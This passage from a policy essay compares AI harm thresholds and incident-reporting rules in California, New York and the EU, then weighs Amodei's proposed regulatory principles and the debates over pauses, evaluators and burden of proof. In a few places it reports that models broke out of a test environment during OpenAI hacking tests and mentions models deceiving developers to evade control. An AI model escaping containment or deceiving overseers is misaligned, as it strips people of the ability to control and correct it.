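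A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the source of the figures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. If the harm occurs, they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must report even a single injury if it results from a loss of control over the model or from the theft of its weights.

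The law does not let the state stop a model. Like OpenAI's framework, it hardly applies to deaths that occur one at a time, so the company with the invented chatbot would probably have nothing to report. California deals with suicide in a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. From July 2027, the companies it covers must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but no number of referrals triggers any further step.

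It is harder to tell whether the break-in at Hugging Face met the definition. Nobody was physically hurt, so the most relevant clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills rather than their honesty, but breaking out of a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deception.

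New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition. It adopts California's figures, which cover smaller disasters, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

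### What counts as a serious incident in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

From December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help providers comply with these rules, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious security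 breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health. A signatory must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed. Each of the ten deaths that the invented company confirms in a normal year would probably require a report.

The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not set an amount of harm at which the Commission should act.

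The Code asks companies to state in advance which large-scale risks they accept. They must define measurable risk levels, based at least on capabilities, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they cannot simply go ahead, and may have to withdraw the model. These rules cover harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code comes closer to a complete decision rule than anything in the American laws, but each company chooses its own level, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

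| Rule | Harm or risk that triggers it | Report | Safeguard | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Within 72 hours | Reasonable care and a means of shutdown | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident; one injury in some cases | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None |
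| RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as SB 53 | Within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | One death or another serious incident | Without undue delay | Measures to reduce large-scale risks | The Commission may ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | A level of risk the company has called unacceptable | Within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | Enough to make the risk acceptable | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |

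### What experts agreed on in 2024

Experts, too, find it easier to agree on reporting than on what should follow. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of people from government, business, universities and civil society, and the others were AI researchers outside it. A public consultation let other people raise points that the experts might have missed.

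Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes, such as triggering closer scrutiny or a pause. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Many worried that conflicts of interest could lead a company to underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below the threshold.

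Most participants thought a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly and inform the main parties concerned, but they disagreed on what else it should do. They also disagreed on how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be and how much weight to give the computing power used in training. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

The survey may exaggerate support for thresholds, because Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. More than half of the invited experts did not take part, and only about 115 answered the question about what to do once a threshold is exceeded. The researchers defined thresholds for capabilities, computing power and estimated risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about thresholds based on observed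 harm. The experts also answered before the break-ins and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Amodei's five principles

When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive also outlined a law that would let the government stop a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the proposal an early outline based on five principles. The details below come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

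| Principle | What the law would require | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains, uses internally or releases a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | How serious an incident must be |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or by outsiders it licenses, with power to block training, internal use or release | How much risk is unacceptable |
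| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent evaluators | What follows if the company ignores them |
| Speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one | How large an advance starts the wait |
| Pacing | Safety and security standards for each level of capability, with power to block a model that misses them | The levels and the standards |

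The speed limit is a waiting period meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A government agency could extend the wait. The speed limit is the only principle that includes a number, which is a length of time rather than an amount of harm.

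The proposal would go further than SB 53 by letting officials block the training or release of a dangerous model. For deaths that occur one at a time, though, the most useful part may be Amodei's call to keep existing liability law in force, which is not among the five principles. A company that followed every rule could still have to compensate a family if it had failed to take reasonable care. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

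thezvi agreed with Amodei about liability and state law but doubted that the first two principles would have any "teeth". He asked who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He could not see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game if they wanted to, and thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same. The main developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

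This is a good objection to mandatory reports. It is less convincing against the power to block a model, because blocking a model would certainly have consequences. But officials could hardly use that power consistently until someone defined an unacceptable risk, for example by setting a pass mark on a standard test.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of the proposals but did not trust Anthropic to support them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports his complaint that Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggested testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports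 it.

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats will have a majority in the next Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*).

### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic began using them without waiting for a law. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, Punto Informatico reports. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, such evaluators are supposed to check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

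Evaluators can discover problems that a company would not put in a report. But companies have trade secrets to protect, and thezvi thinks this is why evaluators have not received all the access they were promised.

Another difficulty is whether auditors are independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that much of the AI safety field has financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders, so Anthropic's friends would end up judging its competitors. The article presents this as a scheme, but the ties alone do not prove one. Still, a rival has good reason to object if its auditor has received money from Anthropic.

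Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in its June framework for legislation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. To satisfy rivals, the law would also have to exclude evaluators with ties to any other developer.

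To check a harm threshold, evaluators would also need access to complaints, injury reports and samples of conversations, and some evaluators should be clinicians.

### The White House accord

Two months before Amodei published his principles, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it also advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators.

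The accord partly settles who should oversee a company's safety work. But it lets the company decide how much harm is too much, and it gives no outsider the power to stop a model. An auditor can only check whether a company followed its own controls. If the invented company's controls required staff to review injuries every week, it could pass the audit by doing so, even if injuries doubled.

The accord's advantage over Amodei's plan is that it is already in place. Six competitors have accepted that an outsider should examine their controls, and a later law could require those controls to include a harm threshold. But a company can leave the accord or ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

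### Which harms count and what could excuse them

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people having different harms in mind. The testing in Amodei's plan targets biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other dangers to national security. Anthropic (2026) had likewise asked in June for tests of "a defined set of catastrophic risks". The practical case for this focus is that regulators have few experts, and that courts, which can compensate a family for a death, could not make up for a pandemic.

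But these tests, like capability thresholds, would miss much of the harm that chatbots do to vulnerable users. States could address that harm in their own laws, but even thezvi, who opposes overriding state laws on frontier models, is somewhat open to a single national rule on matters such as child safety. If Congress adopted such a rule without a harm threshold, states could lose the chance to set their own thresholds.

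People also disagree about how to count the benefits of AI. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will help to cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a pause that delays the cure by three months would lead to about 250,000 more deaths. Anyone who proposes a pause should take such possible deaths seriously, even though nobody can say beforehand whether a given pause would delay a cure.

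The promise of future cures is a much weaker argument for tolerating harm from a particular product. A company cannot use it to excuse the harm its companion app does now, because withdrawing the app would not delay cancer research.

The laws treat a model's benefits differently depending on what they require of the developer. A company in Europe has to report a death even if its chatbot saved ten other people that week, which makes sense because reporting is a small burden. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited only "unreasonable" risks, so a developer could have argued that a model's benefits made its risk reasonable.

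### Who decides and who has to prove it

Developers who want room for judgement can argue that a number fixed in law may soon be wrong. OpenAI wrote in its November proposal that shared safety standards must suit different technical approaches, and that interpreting them will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Testers may also notice dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A rigid legal threshold could even make people less careful if they treat anything below it as safe.

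In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", because everyone bears the risks. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They note that food and medicine makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They don't consider industry initiatives independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

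Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei himself on similar grounds, arguing that even if his concern is genuine, he runs the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The developer's staff may well be best placed to judge whether a test result shows that a model can hide its actions, which is a technical question. But deciding how many deaths a year are acceptable concerns other people's lives, and knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to decide that alone. A public body could set the limit and let developers choose how to stay below it, as regulators do in other industries.

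Public bodies would need much more preparation to set thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on how to define or measure thresholds. Policymakers would have to do much of the remaining work. If Congress overrode the state laws before that work was done, the country could have neither state rules nor a working federal threshold for some time.

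The burden of proof may matter more than the number. OpenAI's proposal would require a developer to show that it can monitor a model before making a much more capable one. The October draft that Bullock criticised would require the government to show that catastrophic harm was imminent. If experts believed that a model had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster within two years, the developer would probably have to stop under OpenAI's proposal, because it could not show that the model was safe. It could continue under the October draft, because the government could not show that a disaster was imminent.

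### Who pays for a false alarm

If a regulator blocks a harmless model, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product. If the regulator lets a harmful one through, other people may be hurt. Companies therefore have a reason to set thresholds too high. Regulators have a reason to set them too low, because the public blames regulators for a disaster but seldom notices when a good product arrives late.

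David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes Amodei's plans and calls testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he argues that agencies take years to approve aircraft and medicines, and that China will win if AI models face similar waits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

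Regulation also tends to take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with as few as 10^25 calculations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. He says a start-up adapting an open model of that size would presumably have to follow all the rules. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million.

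Sacks thinks Anthropic is lobbying for too much regulation, while Bullock thinks it is lobbying for too little. They may be describing different drafts, but both could be right about the same law if it covered thousands of companies and let the government block almost nothing. Such a law would burden small firms without restraining the largest ones.

People who want development to stop think a missed disaster would be far worse than any false alarm. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until the country has comprehensive federal rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Worse, a company could continue dangerous work with official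 approval. On this view, the break-ins of 2026 are reason enough to stop, because they show that developers have already lost control of models much weaker than those they hope to build.

If the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield believe, passing them shouldn't reassure anyone. But poor tests also make it hard to know when to end a pause. The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause when federal rules are in place, and those rules could be weak.

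The formula for acting on weak evidence, p > C / (C + H), shows why the two sides can look at the same evidence and disagree. Suppose one person considers a disaster 99 times as bad as a needless pause. She should support a pause if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Another person thinks a pause would let China take the lead, which he considers half as bad as the disaster. He should wait until the chance is above 33 percent. If they both put it at 10 percent, better tests of the model will not settle their argument unless the results move the estimate below 1 percent or above 33 percent. They would make more progress by discussing whether a pause would give China the lead.

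### Whether one company or country can act alone

A statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing their work. Companies would then no longer have to fear that rivals will keep going while they slow down. But rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

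OpenAI also complains about acting alone. It writes that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. It has some reason to worry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model.

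Countries have the same problem. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose American developers each train three frontier models a year and wait 90 days before using each one for research. If every wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, they would lose about nine months a year, which could use up the whole lead. The real loss would be smaller, since people and older models would continue the research. If they waited 14 days, as Anthropic does now, they would lose at most six weeks a year.

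Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even the longer waits too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The speed limit controls only when a company may use a model, not how much more capable the next one may be. The same 90-day wait can therefore seem dangerously short to someone who fears losing control of AI, but more than long enough to someone who fears losing to China.

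thezvi considers the fear of China exaggerated. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies slowed down. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei would, his disagreement with the people who want to stop is mainly about whether such a pause is possible. If he would not, he must think that the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even without a race.

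Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager to slow down. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in AI. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with support for limits on the chips China can buy.

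A country can still set a harm threshold for products sold to its own people, because foreign companies that want those customers have to meet it too. The EU's rules already work this way, so a Chinese developer that offers one of the most capable models in Europe has to report a user's death just as an American one does.
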